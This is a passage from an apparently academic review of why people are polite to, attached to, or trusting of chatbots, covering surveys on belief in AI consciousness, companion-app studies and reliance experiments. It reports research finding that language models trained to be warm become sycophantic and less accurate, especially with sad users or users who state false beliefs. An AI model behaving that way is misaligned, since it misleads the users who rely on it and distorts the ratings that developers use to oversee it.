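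This conclusion does not follow. The hypothesis for mindful processing predicted that the two sets of distances would be unrelated. But any two groups of people who know that a book differs more from a robot than from a newspaper will produce related distances, however carefully they think. The group without preparation also answered questions about 19 pairs of technologies, which invites reflection. Nobody in the study interacted with any of the machines, so the study measured how people compare technologies, not how they respond to one in use.

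None of these experiments isolates mindlessness. Bhatti and Robert, in *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?*, call on researchers to distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism and find ways to measure each. Lombard and Xu recommend combining methods, such as having people think aloud during an interaction and interviewing them afterwards. However, thinking aloud may itself make people more thoughtful, and brain recordings, another possible method, rarely correspond to a single mental state.

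### What each explanation predicts

A more promising approach is to change the circumstances and see whether people still respond socially. The predictions depend on the version of mindlessness. Langer treats mindless behaviour as a lapse of attention, so it should stop when something makes people think. Reeves and Nass made a stronger claim about social responses to media: "thinking will not make it go away". The table therefore treats habit and reflex separately.

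| Explanation | Under distraction | After a reminder that the partner is a machine | With greater experience | When belief changes but cues do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless habit | As strong or stronger | Weaker while the person keeps it in mind | Persists, unless a new habit for machines replaces it | No change |
| Mindless reflex | As strong or stronger | Little change | No change | No change |
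| Deliberate attribution | Weaker, if acting on the belief takes thought | Little change, unless it makes the person doubt that the machine has a mind | Depends on what the person learns about the machine | Changes with the belief |
| Pretence | Weaker, if playing along takes effort | Little lasting change, since the person already knew | Depends on whether the game stays enjoyable | Little change while the character stays convincing |
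| Two processes | Holds up with strong cues, weaker with weak ones | Larger effect when cues are weak | Varies with the person and the machine | Larger effect when cues are weak |

The last row follows Lombard and Xu. The threshold model would replace strong and weak cues with quick and considered responses.

Researchers have the most evidence on the effects of changing what people believe. In several experiments described earlier, people responded less socially to the same words when they thought a machine had written them. Neither version of mindlessness predicts this by itself. But the label changed whether people believed a human was there at all. To test deliberate attribution, experiments need participants who all know the partner is a machine and differ only in their view of its mind.

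The office worker from the earlier example might also type "thanks" after a chatbot repairs her spreadsheet. If she then closes the window, she is probably not hoping for a better answer. The explanations differ about what she would do in other circumstances.

Suppose a woman who usually thanks a chatbot is typing while a colleague talks to her. If she thanks it out of a habit of thanking people, she will probably still do so, perhaps more reliably than usual. If she thanks it because she has thought about its feelings, or because she enjoys treating it as a character, she is more likely to stop. The test is imperfect because a busy person may skip any message that isn't necessary.

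Suppose the chatbot displays a notice that it is an AI system. If she typed the word out of inattentive habit, she may pause and delete it. If it was a reflex, the notice should make little difference. It also shouldn't matter much if she was playing along or believes that AI systems can have feelings, because she already knows she is talking to one.

After a year of daily use, a curt style that she uses only with machines may have replaced the habit. She may have tired of pretending, or the chatbot may have become a running joke that she keeps up. Her belief may have grown stronger or weaker, depending on whether she has come to see the chatbot as a companion or as a program that repeats itself.

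Finally, suppose she reads an article that convinces her that chatbots feel nothing, while the chatbot stays the same. She should stop thanking it if belief was the reason, but carry on if she was acting from habit or pretence. This is the clearest of the four tests. However, the article might also draw her attention to the habit, so a comparison group should read an equally long article about chatbots that does not mention feelings.

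Even a clear result could mislead if people have different reasons for thanking a chatbot. If 40 users in 100 do so, 20 from habit and 20 because they think it may have feelings, convincing all of them that it has none would cut the number to 20. Judging by the average, belief would seem to have a moderate influence on everyone, when it fully explains the behaviour of half of those 40 users and has no effect on the other half. Researchers would therefore need to observe the same people before and after their beliefs change, often enough to distinguish the effect of the change from ordinary variation in whether someone says thank you.

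## What LLM users believe and whether it drives what they do

If people are kind to chatbots because they think chatbots have feelings, that belief should be common among people who are kind to them, and changing it should change how they behave. Surveys can measure how common the belief is, but showing that it affects behaviour takes an experiment that changes what people believe about a chatbot without changing the chatbot.

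### How many people think chatbots are conscious

In July 2023, Colombatto and Fleming (2024) asked 300 people in the United States to rate how conscious ChatGPT was, from 1 (it clearly had no experiences) to 100 (it clearly did). About 67% chose a number above 1. The University of Waterloo's announcement of the study, *Is AI conscious?*, summarized this as "Most people say yes". Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* drew a similar conclusion.

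The answers do not support those headlines. The 67% includes anyone who chose 2 out of 100, which is very close to a no. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked the same question a year later in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. A majority again chose a number above 1, but half of the sample answered 6 or lower.

Other researchers have worded the question differently. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked for the probability that AI systems already had subjective experience, which it defined as experiencing the world from a single point of view, including perceptions and feelings. *She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) asked heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika whether any current AI system was sentient. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports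 ratings on a 100-point scale from an online panel in Poland.

| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming (2023 data) | 300 US residents | How conscious is ChatGPT, from 1 to 100? | 67% above 1; average 25.6 |
| Colombatto and colleagues (2024 data) | 410 US adults | Same | 57% above 1; average 21.5, median 6 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | Similar | 74% gave at least minimal consciousness |
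| Dreksler and colleagues (2024 data) | 825 US adults | How likely is it that AI systems have subjective experience now? | Median 5%, average 16% |
| | 582 AI researchers | Same | Median 1%, average 12% |
| Manoli and colleagues | 103 heavy Replika users | Is any current AI system sentient? | 27.2% yes |
| | 101 heavy ChatGPT users | Same | 8.9% yes |

The typical American in these surveys thought it unlikely that AI was conscious but did not rule it out. The question about probability gives the clearest answers. A rating of 30 out of 100, by contrast, could mean either "probably not conscious" or "conscious to some degree". Vaguer wording can produce much higher figures. Verasight's *Seven in ten say animals, nature, or robots can experience feelings* (2026) reports that 68% of Americans agree that non-human entities such as animals, nature or robots have feelings, but someone thinking of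 a dog could agree without having any view about robots.

The share of people who gave ChatGPT the lowest possible rating rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. People in the later survey also did a task in which they received advice, but this does not explain the rise, because those who rated ChatGPT before the task gave even lower ratings than those who rated it afterwards. Colombatto and colleagues suspected that the two samples differed. Both surveys concern much weaker chatbots than those available in late 2026.

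Belief seems to depend more on which AI products people use than on how often they use chatbots. Colombatto and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT about 4.5 points higher for each step up an eight-step scale of how often they used companion apps. How often they used general chatbots made no significant difference in the same analysis, although the 2023 survey had linked greater use with higher ratings.

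People who readily see minds in machines may be more likely to choose companion apps, so users' belief that AI is conscious does not show that the apps persuaded them. Manoli and colleagues found that Replika users were more inclined than ChatGPT users to anthropomorphise technology in general and to think AI has a soul or spirit. That inclination could explain both their choice of app and their belief in sentience, or it could have grown while they were using Replika.

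People also disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes a survey in which an LLM seemed more conscious when its text contained emotion and self-reflection, while apparent knowledge mattered less. But the same cue made an LLM seem more conscious to some people and less so to others, so a small average effect can hide strong reactions in opposite directions.

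### What an answer can mean

A user who says "my chatbot cares about me" may not believe it. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that such a statement can express, from strategic pretence to delusion. A survey respondent may give the answer that seems expected, or answer out of loyalty to an online fan community. A user may also imagine that the chatbot cares, as people do with cartoon characters, while believing that it does not.

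People can also accept a statement as a working assumption without believing it. Someone might treat a chatbot as conscious because it seems worse to mistreat a conscious being than to be needlessly kind to a program. People might also treat an AI assistant as having beliefs, goals and intentions because, as *Three frameworks for AI mentality* notes, they can use this to predict what it will say.

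Acceptance does not fit neatly into any of the three main explanations. A user who decides to be courteous in case the chatbot has feelings is not acting mindlessly or playing a game, but does not believe that it has feelings either.

Manoli and colleagues also interviewed 15 ChatGPT users and 15 Replika users, and most of them said things like "please" and "thank you" to their chatbots during tasks. Yet only about 9% of the ChatGPT users in the survey thought any AI system was already sentient. If the interviewees were typical of heavy users, most courtesy to ChatGPT comes from people who don't believe this. The figures are therefore evidence against confident belief in sentience as the main reason people are polite to ordinary chatbots, but not against a suspicion that the chatbot might have feelings.

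Colombatto and colleagues measured behaviour as well as belief. Participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each question, they saw an answer presented as ChatGPT's, though it came from an earlier participant, and could then change their own. People who rated ChatGPT as more conscious were no more likely to switch to its answer (correlation −0.10), although they reported trusting ChatGPT more in general (0.25).

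The belief was linked to what people said about trust, but not to more trusting behaviour. This is weak evidence about social responses, because whether a chatbot has feelings has little to do with whether it can correctly state the population of Colombia. A better test would measure whether people who think a chatbot is conscious are kinder to it or help it more.

### Changing what people are told

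Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) cites the 2023 experiment among studies showing that favourable descriptions make people more accepting and trusting of AI. But a person who hears that a program aims to manipulate its users has good reason to trust it less, whether or not they think it can feel. An effect on trust therefore shows that beliefs about a chatbot can change how people judge it, but not that believing it has feelings makes people treat it kindly.

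Silva Luna and colleagues varied the descriptions of AI that people read in two experiments in Germany. In the first, 862 people read an article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors did. The article emphasised either progress or risk. When it did not describe the chatbot as humanlike or machine-like, the progress version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale.

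In the second experiment, 868 people again read either a progress or a risk version of an article, this time about AI and labour shortages, and then asked a chatbot about devices that connect brains to computers. The article's tone had no significant direct effect on how much they trusted the chatbot. Parasocial interaction, a one-sided sense of having a relationship with a media figure, differed by only 0.04 points between the two versions (with an interval from −0.15 to 0.23).

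The chatbot's own manner mattered more. Some people talked to "Kai", which had a human picture and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a computer chip and a terse style. Talking to Kai rather than InfoBot increased parasocial interaction by about half a point (0.54, interval 0.34 to 0.74).

These results do not show that cues influence people more than beliefs do. The article in the second experiment was about AI's effects on work, not about whether AI has a mind or about the chatbot people went on to use. The effect of Kai's design also fits every explanation, since its name and warmth could trigger a habit, make it seem more likely to have feelings, or make it a better character to play along with.

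People with more "AI competence" responded to Kai's design about as strongly as everyone else. The competence score combined knowledge of AI with frequent use and a positive attitude, so an expert who dislikes AI and an enthusiast who knows little about it could get the same score. The result therefore does not establish that the response is a reflex that knowledge cannot override.

Careless answers may also have hidden some effects. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude people who gave the same answer to every question in more than one block, but this would have removed about three-quarters of the sample. Before analysing the data, they relaxed the rule to exclude only people who did this in five or more blocks.

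An experiment that used an article to change whether people believe a chatbot has feelings would need many participants, because the article would persuade only some readers. Suppose it raises the share of users who think a chatbot can feel from 10% to 30%, and that this belief makes a person 30 percentage points more likely to thank the chatbot. The article would raise the share who thank it by only 6 points (0.20 × 0.30), perhaps from 40% to 46%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take more than 1,000 people in each group. The researchers would also have to check that the article had changed people's beliefs. Otherwise, a null result could mean either that the belief doesn't affect whether people thank the chatbot or that the article didn't persuade anyone.

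### Three weeks with a companion

Belief might matter more when people use a chatbot for company. In Guingrich and Graziano's three-week trial, 155 of the 183 participants finished, 78 who had chatted with Replika and 77 who had played word games. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health (how satisfied and supported people feel in their social lives), or how much they thought their daily activity had affected their relationships. With groups this size, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

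The Replika group reported a stronger desire for company and support after the first and second weeks, but the difference was gone by the end of the third.

Guingrich and Graziano also asked people whether Replika could feel pain, was conscious of itself, could plan and so on. Participants who attributed more humanlike qualities to it reported larger effects on their social lives (correlation 0.52), generally for the better. People who had wanted company more at the start tended to anthropomorphise Replika more (0.40), as Epley and colleagues' theory predicts. But loneliness at the start did not predict anthropomorphism (0.03).

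The researchers proposed that wanting company leads people to see a chatbot as humanlike, which makes it affect their social lives more. In their statistical model, anthropomorphism accounted for about 57% of the link between wanting company and reported social effects. But the researchers randomly assigned only the use of Replika, so feeling helped by it may have led people to see it as more humanlike.

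People who attributed more humanlike qualities to the word games also reported that the games had affected their social lives more (a correlation of 0.33). It seems unlikely that many of them treated their families differently because they thought a crossword was conscious. Some people may give stronger answers to any question, which would produce such a correlation for both the games and the chatbot. Anthropomorphism was related to people's own judgments of the chatbot's influence but not to their scores on the social health questionnaire, which did not mention the chatbot.

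Most participants did not become attached enough to Replika to keep using it. In a survey four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika group said they had kept chatting with it, while 62% of the word-game group said they had kept playing. People who choose a companion app may respond very differently from people who are randomly assigned one.

### Attachment without belief

Many people who use AI for company describe having a relationship with it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 31% of people who use AI for social and emotional purposes consider their chatbot a friend, and another 15% say their relationship is more complicated than that.

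People can form such attachments without believing that the chatbot has a mind. Manoli and colleagues use the term "bounded personhood" for cases where users are deeply attached to a chatbot but refuse to grant it real human qualities. One man said he was married to his Replika and expecting a virtual child with it, but he called their world "make-believe" and was not ready to believe that it truly had thoughts and emotions. A ChatGPT user doubted that the chatbot was alive but hesitated to delete the app because that would feel like "killing it".

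The pattern was common but far from universal. About half of the Replika interviewees attributed real humanlike qualities to their chatbots, so belief could explain some of their attachment. The interviewees were volunteers from a survey of heavy users, and people who feel little for their chatbots would have had less reason to take part.

Some interviewees seem to describe mindless responses. One man spoke of "automatically treating ChatGPT as a person" although he knew it was an AI system. Most interviewees said that conversations felt real at the time, and that they concluded this was impossible only when they stopped to think. *The Embodied Hijack* cites a review that similarly found that users attributed beliefs, intentions and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems lacked them.

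The same evidence also fits pretence, which can become as effortless as reading a novel. Several users kept control of the relationship, as they would in a game. One woman was "heartbroken" when her Replika said that it wanted a week or two away from her. She then deleted the conversation from its memory. Her distress seems to have been real, but she could also remove the episode from the story.

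Both accounts allow people to have strong feelings about a chatbot while denying that it has a mind, so finding both in the same people does not show which account is right. Knowing what users thought during the conversation would help, but asking them in an interview whether a chatbot is sentient makes them reflect on the question, and their answers may differ from what they thought at the time. Some may also deny believing that it has feelings because they fear ridicule. Attachment does not always need a social explanation either, since people can be reluctant to part with an old car without treating it as a person or pretending that it is one.

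Users may also relate to chatbots in different ways. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) cites research in which some people treated their relationship with a chatbot as a game, others as a way to reflect on themselves, and others as a meaningful bond. The man who spoke of make-believe may be playing along, while another Replika user with equally strong feelings may believe the chatbot has a mind.

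Attachment could also produce belief. Someone who has confided in a chatbot for months may come to believe that it cares, because thinking otherwise would be painful or embarrassing. Surveys that find more belief among attached users cannot show which causes the other. Researchers could randomly assign new users to a warm or an impersonal chatbot and measure whether those who become more attached later believe more strongly in its mind. But warmth might also persuade people directly that the chatbot has feelings, so the researchers would need to measure attachment and belief repeatedly to see which changed first. A separate experiment could change people's beliefs and measure whether their attachment changes.

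### Predictions still to test

According to Peters, studies of whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied entirely on what people say. He suggests looking for attitudes that people do not report, for example with an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people sort words or pictures into paired categories. If they sort faster when "chatbot" is paired with "conscious" than when it is paired with "not conscious", they associate chatbots with consciousness, whatever they say.

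Such an association would not amount to a belief, however, because people could pick it up from films and advertising, or from months of playing along with a companion chatbot. The test might show that a user's denial is incomplete, but it could not distinguish habit from pretence.

Distracting people would be more informative, because a habit should survive distraction better than a considered belief or a game that takes effort. None of the surveys and experiments above used distraction or time pressure. Researchers could have people remember a long number while an LLM chatbot helps them, then count how many thank it or agree to do tedious work in return. The chatbot's replies would have to be fixed in advance, because distracted people write shorter messages, and an LLM might respond differently to those.

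Physiological recordings could show whether the distress that users describe is real. Researchers could measure sweating or heart rate while people delete a chatbot they have used for weeks, and again while they delete one they have barely used. A stronger reaction to losing the familiar one would suggest that users were not just exaggerating in interviews. It would not show that they believed the chatbot had a mind, since people's hearts also race during films they know to be fiction.

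The effect of changing belief alone is also still unknown. The experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues changed how people read about AI, and Pataranutaporn and colleagues changed what people believed about an AI's motives. Neither isolated the belief that a chatbot can feel, which is most likely to explain why someone would thank it or feel guilty about deleting it.

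## Trust and reliance

Researchers use "trust" to mean liking a system, saying that one trusts it, or acting on its answers, which is when wrong answers do most of their damage. People can do any of these without the others. For example, someone can thank a chatbot and miss it when it is gone, but still check everything it tells them.

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided how much money to donate after discussing the decision with an LLM or another person, or after getting no advice. They rated the LLM as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic, but donations did not differ between the groups.

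This does not show that trust in an LLM has no effect on behaviour. The human advisers did not change average donations either, perhaps because giving to charity depends on people's values as much as on facts. The average could also have stayed the same if some advisers argued for giving more, others for giving less, and people followed them.

### Following right answers and wrong ones

Reliance on an AI system is appropriate when people follow its right answers and reject its wrong ones. Following a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. If a chatbot gets a yes-or-no question wrong, anyone who rejects its answer ends up with the right one.

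| User | Right answers followed (of 80) | Wrong answers followed (of 20) | Total followed | Final answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Seldom checks | 76 | 14 | 90 | 82 |
| Checks well | 72 | 4 | 76 | 88 |

The user who checks the chatbot's answers well accepts the fewest of them and gets the most questions right. A researcher who counted only how often people agreed with the chatbot could not tell this user from someone who rejected 24 answers at random.

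In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) compared how people relied on an AI's right and wrong answers. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions, and most participants also saw answers from a supposed AI search engine, half of them wrong. Among people who saw the answers in plain form, 88.5% of final answers were correct when the AI was right, but only 33.0% were correct when it was wrong. People without the AI did worse on the questions it answered correctly (77.9%) and far better on those it got wrong (64.7%).

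At those rates, access to the AI would improve people's accuracy only if the AI were right more than about 75% of the time, because at that point the 10.6-point gain from its right answers balances the 31.7-point loss from its wrong ones. Real users might follow a more accurate system more closely, which would change the figure.

People can also make worse decisions by rejecting too much advice. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Participants rejected about 28% of the right advice and followed about 61% of the wrong advice, so they made the appropriate choice in roughly 64% of cases, compared with the 75% they would have reached by accepting everything. More detailed advice together with explanations raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but did not help people tell right advice from wrong.

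### What each explanation predicts

If trust is a mindless response to social cues, a humanlike voice or a friendly manner should make people follow an LLM's answers more often, whether the answers are right or wrong. Knowing the facts about LLMs would not protect people from following wrong answers, at least when they weren't paying attention, so developers would have to change the interface.

If people trust a chatbot because they deliberately attribute human qualities to it, correcting that belief should reduce their trust. Someone who thinks a chatbot cares about them may assume that it would not mislead them, and should become more careful after learning that it does not care.

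If the pretence account is right, warmth should raise engagement but not reliance. People who enjoy a character may talk to it for longer without relying on what it tells them, just as theatregoers can like a doctor in a play without following his medical advice.

### A voice, a pronoun and an admission of doubt

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested the effects of a voice and the word "I" with 2,165 American adults. Participants clicked a button to put 20 prepared questions about health, careers, medication, travel and cooking to a simulated LLM. Some people only read the answers, while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The answers were the same for everyone apart from the opening words, which were either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

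The voice made the system seem more humanlike by less than one point on a 25-point scale, and people who heard it rated the answers as more accurate. But it did not significantly change how trustworthy they found the system overall, and it had no general effect on whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere. The word "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike. Compared with its average effect, "I" raised accuracy ratings for answers about medication and lowered them for answers about careers, which none of the explanations predicts.

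People who found the system more humanlike also trusted it more. However, the anthropomorphism score included a rating of competence, so some of that link was built into the measure.

*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations using the same two cues. Adults aged 18 to 26 rated the system as less humanlike, trustworthy and accurate than older adults did. The voice still raised ratings of accuracy in every generation, with no sign that the effect differed between them. This pattern is consistent with a mindless response, in which scepticism lowers trust overall but does not weaken the effect of the cue. However, these studies recorded ratings and intentions, and participants did not have to act on an answer.

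In two of the groups Kim and colleagues studied, the AI expressed doubt in half of its answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems..."). People shown first-person doubt agreed with the AI less often than people shown plain answers (74.8% against 80.9%) and got more questions right (72.8% against 63.9%). They were also less willing to use the system in future, although they rated it about as trustworthy and humanlike as the plain-answer group did.

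Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that were not significant. First-person and impersonal doubt did not differ significantly in their effects on agreement or accuracy, so the results do not show that the word "I" made the difference.

The researchers chose at random which answers the AI would express doubt about, so its doubt was unrelated to whether it was wrong. If people had rejected more of those answers without checking them, they would have lost as many points on right answers as they gained on wrong ones. They gained overall because doubt prompted some of them to check. In the first-person group, people said they had based 34% of their final answers on their own internet search when the AI expressed doubt, and 23% when it did not.

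The way an answer expresses doubt or confidence can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it was introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". All three phrases contain "I", so the differences came from the confidence they expressed. It is sensible to consider a speaker's confidence if it usually indicates accuracy, and people would also be warier of a printed timetable marked "subject to change". The results therefore support changing the interface, but they don't show that trust is a social response.

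### A friendlier chatbot in six countries

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues ran the broadest test of humanlike design, a pair of experiments reported in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food. On a rating scale, 75% placed it on the "conscious" side. But when they explained in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. They wrote about how the conversation flowed, whether the chatbot understood their point of view and how fast it replied.

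The second experiment varied how humanlike the chatbot was for 2,400 people in six countries. The most humanlike version had a name, a human emoji, an informal style and uneven response times. It also showed empathy and asked friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, people rated it 0.39 points more humanlike than the plainest version, and they sent it more messages (d = 0.25).

Participants then played a trust game for real money, in which they could send the AI up to 100 points in the hope of a return. They sent almost exactly the same amount to the most and least humanlike versions (d = 0.002), and the sample was large enough to rule out a difference as large as d = 0.2. Self-reported trust did not rise significantly across the whole sample either.

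The pretence account predicts this pattern of more engagement without more trust. The pattern would also make sense if trust depends on competence, because people did not rate the humanlike versions as more competent or intelligent. The game may also have been a poor test of whether warmth increases trust. The researchers told participants that the AI wanted to maximise its own points, which gave them a good reason not to be swayed by its friendliness. Sending points to an AI also shows whether people expect it to share, not whether they believe what it tells them about medicine.

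The effects seemed to differ between countries. Humanlike design raised self-reported trust in Brazil, whereas in Japan a version with the humanlike appearance but without the extra warmth lowered it. If these differences are real, they count against universality, but the evidence for them is much weaker than for the overall null result. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made 108 comparisons, estimating the effects of three versions on six outcomes in six countries. About five of these would be significant by chance if humanlike design had no effect anywhere. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large effects, and the researchers described the country results as exploratory.

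### Warmth when the answer is wrong

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tested whether people follow a warm chatbot's mistakes. They gave 199 people six obscure factual questions, such as which man-eating animal had killed the most people. A warm or a neutral chatbot answered each one, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

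When the chatbot was wrong, people agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The mindlessness explanation predicts this kind of harm, which the trust game could not have detected. Access to other sources did not prevent overreliance. Some participants checked every answer and others never checked, depending largely on their existing attitudes.

Yazan and colleagues called the influence of warmth subconscious, but a difference between two groups cannot show whether participants were aware of that influence. Some may have noticed the friendly tone and taken it as a sign of a better product. Participants also earned £0.10 for each question they answered, apparently even if they got it wrong, so they had little reason to spend time checking.

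People who knew more about chatbots were more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. This seems to be evidence against the idea that people respond socially by a reflex that knowledge cannot override, though these people may just be better at finding answers. To show that knowledge protects against warmth, the researchers would need to find that warmth increased agreement with the chatbot less among knowledgeable users than among others.

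The result also needs repeating with more people. In the much larger experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a warm tone did not significantly change how people judged their own behaviour in a quarrel. People may rely on tone more when they have no idea what the answer is than when they already have an opinion.

### Warmer models that make more mistakes

Warmth could do harm even if it didn't affect users' trust. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) further trained five LLMs on conversations in which GPT-4o had rewritten the replies to be warmer, with instructions to preserve their meaning and accuracy. They then tested the original and warm versions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical knowledge.

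The warm versions made more mistakes on all four tests, with error rates 7.4 percentage points higher on average. The gap was wider in some situations:

- 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness.
- 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France.
- 12.1 points when a message combined a false belief with an emotion.

Retraining alone did not cause the problem. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, concise versions of the same replies, the changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Four of the five warm models did about as well as their originals on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the loss of accuracy.

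Warmth training could make users wrong more often even if they trust the chatbot no more than before. Suppose it raises a chatbot's error rate from 20% to 27%, and users respond to its answers as Kim and colleagues' participants did to plain ones. Users would then be wrong 67% of the time when the chatbot is wrong and 11.5% of the time when it is right, so their overall error rate would rise from 22.6% (0.20 × 67 + 0.80 × 11.5) to 26.5%. The rise would be larger if warmth also made users more likely to accept wrong answers, as Yazan and colleagues found.

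Experience may not protect users from overreliance either. Chatbots are less accurate when users are sad or mistaken, so someone who has learned from ordinary questions how often a chatbot is right will rely on it too much at those times.

How far this applies to current products is uncertain, because the models date from 2024 and companies may use more elaborate training that preserves accuracy. Instructing three of the models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy. Ibrahim and colleagues did not claim that every way of making a model warm makes it less accurate, and they suggested training on examples of warm but honest disagreement.

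### Trust in a machine that is usually right

A rival explanation is that people trust LLMs because LLMs are often right. On this view, experiments that deliberately include wrong answers make users look more gullible than they are. A person whose usual chatbot is right nine times in ten has good reason to accept an answer to a difficult medical question in an experiment, and cannot know that the researchers have made half of the answers wrong.

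When a machine performs as well as a human partner, people on average trust the two about equally. In the cross-national experiment, humanlike design changed neither perceived competence nor trust. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 2,000 interactions and found that an LLM's competence predicted how much people trusted it but not how much they anthropomorphised it, so people can apparently come to trust an LLM without seeing it as more human.

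But the same analysis found that warmth and cognitive empathy (understanding what the user thinks and feels) also predicted trust. Yazan and colleagues cite an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues (2025) in which people trusted an extroverted LLM financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse.

The two explanations are hard to separate because humanlike cues may themselves work partly as signs of quality, and because trust can rest on something other than performance. Lee and See's 2004 review, as summarised by Fabes and colleagues, named three bases for trust in automation: what a system does, how it works and why its designers built it. Warmth might persuade people that a chatbot means well without changing their opinion of its accuracy.

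Researchers need to know how accurate users think a chatbot is to separate reliance based on perceived competence from reliance based on social response. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that varied the adviser's type and helpfulness. Participants then estimated how often the adviser had been wrong and judged whether any errors were more likely to be honest mistakes or attempts to mislead.

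A fuller test would vary a chatbot's accuracy and warmth independently over several dozen questions and reveal the right answer after each one. If trust depends on competence, any extra trust in the warm version should disappear as people learn how often it is right. But suppose both groups correctly estimate that their chatbot is right 70% of the time, and people still follow the warm one on 85% of questions and the neutral one on 75%. A difference in perceived accuracy could not explain that ten-point gap.

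The gap between the warm and neutral chatbots might come from politeness, since contradicting a friendly adviser can feel rude. Researchers could check this as in the politeness experiments, by collecting some participants' final answers on paper. If people were only being polite, the gap should disappear in those answers. Half of the participants could also read beforehand about how LLMs work and why they make mistakes. This might make them warier of both chatbots, so researchers would need to check whether it also narrowed the gap.

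## Human oversight, user ratings and disclosure rules

People control AI systems partly by judging their answers and partly by stepping in when something goes wrong. Politeness towards a chatbot could distort those judgements, and sympathy for it could delay intervention. Lawmakers have begun to require companies to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but this helps only if people treat chatbots socially because they forget or don't know that they are machines.

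### Ratings collected inside a chat

Developers use people's judgements to train chatbots and to choose between versions of them. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* (2022) reports that developers of spoken dialogue systems typically average all users' ratings and use the result to improve the system. If people soften their criticism when the system itself asks for their rating, as they did in the original politeness experiment, these averages will be too high.

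This could mislead a developer. Suppose, as an invented example, that model A is better than model B by 0.2 standard deviations. Users rate A in an independent questionnaire but rate B when prompted in B's own chat, where politeness raises ratings by 0.3. B will then appear better by 0.1. Collecting more ratings would not remove this bias. With 10,000 ratings for each model, the 95% interval around B's apparent lead would run from about 0.07 to 0.13, so the developer would wrongly conclude with confidence that B is better.

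These numbers are only an illustration. An inflation of 0.3 is close to the largest effect compatible with Heyselaar's repeat of the politeness experiment, and her best estimate was about zero. Users might be more tactful when rating an LLM than her participants were when rating a desktop computer, or they might not be tactful at all, since a thumbs-up button under an answer may not feel like a question from the chatbot.

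Rating each model inside its own chat would solve the problem if politeness raised both ratings equally, but people may be more tactful to a friendly model. If politeness adds 0.1 to the rating of a businesslike model A and 0.3 to that of a warm model B, the two will appear equally good when A is 0.2 better. Training on such ratings would reward warmth over quality, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate. That finding comes from experiments, but the earlier steps in this argument are inference.

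Politeness could also hide faults. If users give a 5 out of 10 to an answer that deserves a 3, but an 8 to one that deserves an 8, the gap shrinks from five points to three. The developer could still tell which answer was better, but would underestimate how bad the worse one was.

The evidence that any of this happens with chatbots is indirect. *Understanding How People Rate Their Conversations* found that more agreeable users gave a conversational agent higher ratings. They may have been polite or enjoyed the conversation more. Either way, two equally good chatbots could receive different ratings if one attracts more agreeable users.

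Few people are courteous in their messages to AI systems, though their tone is weak evidence of how they rate the systems. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) classified users' tone in 250,000 conversations as blunt (81.5%), neutral (11.6%), polite (5.6%), rude (0.9%) or deferential (0.4%). The polite share is close to the 4.7% in the much smaller study of people planning trips and gifts.

Researchers could randomly assign users to give their ratings inside the chat or on an independent form. A gap between these two groups' ratings would be easier to interpret than a gap between users' ratings and those of outsiders who read the same conversations. The outsiders would not know exactly what the user had wanted, and the chatbot would not have flattered them.

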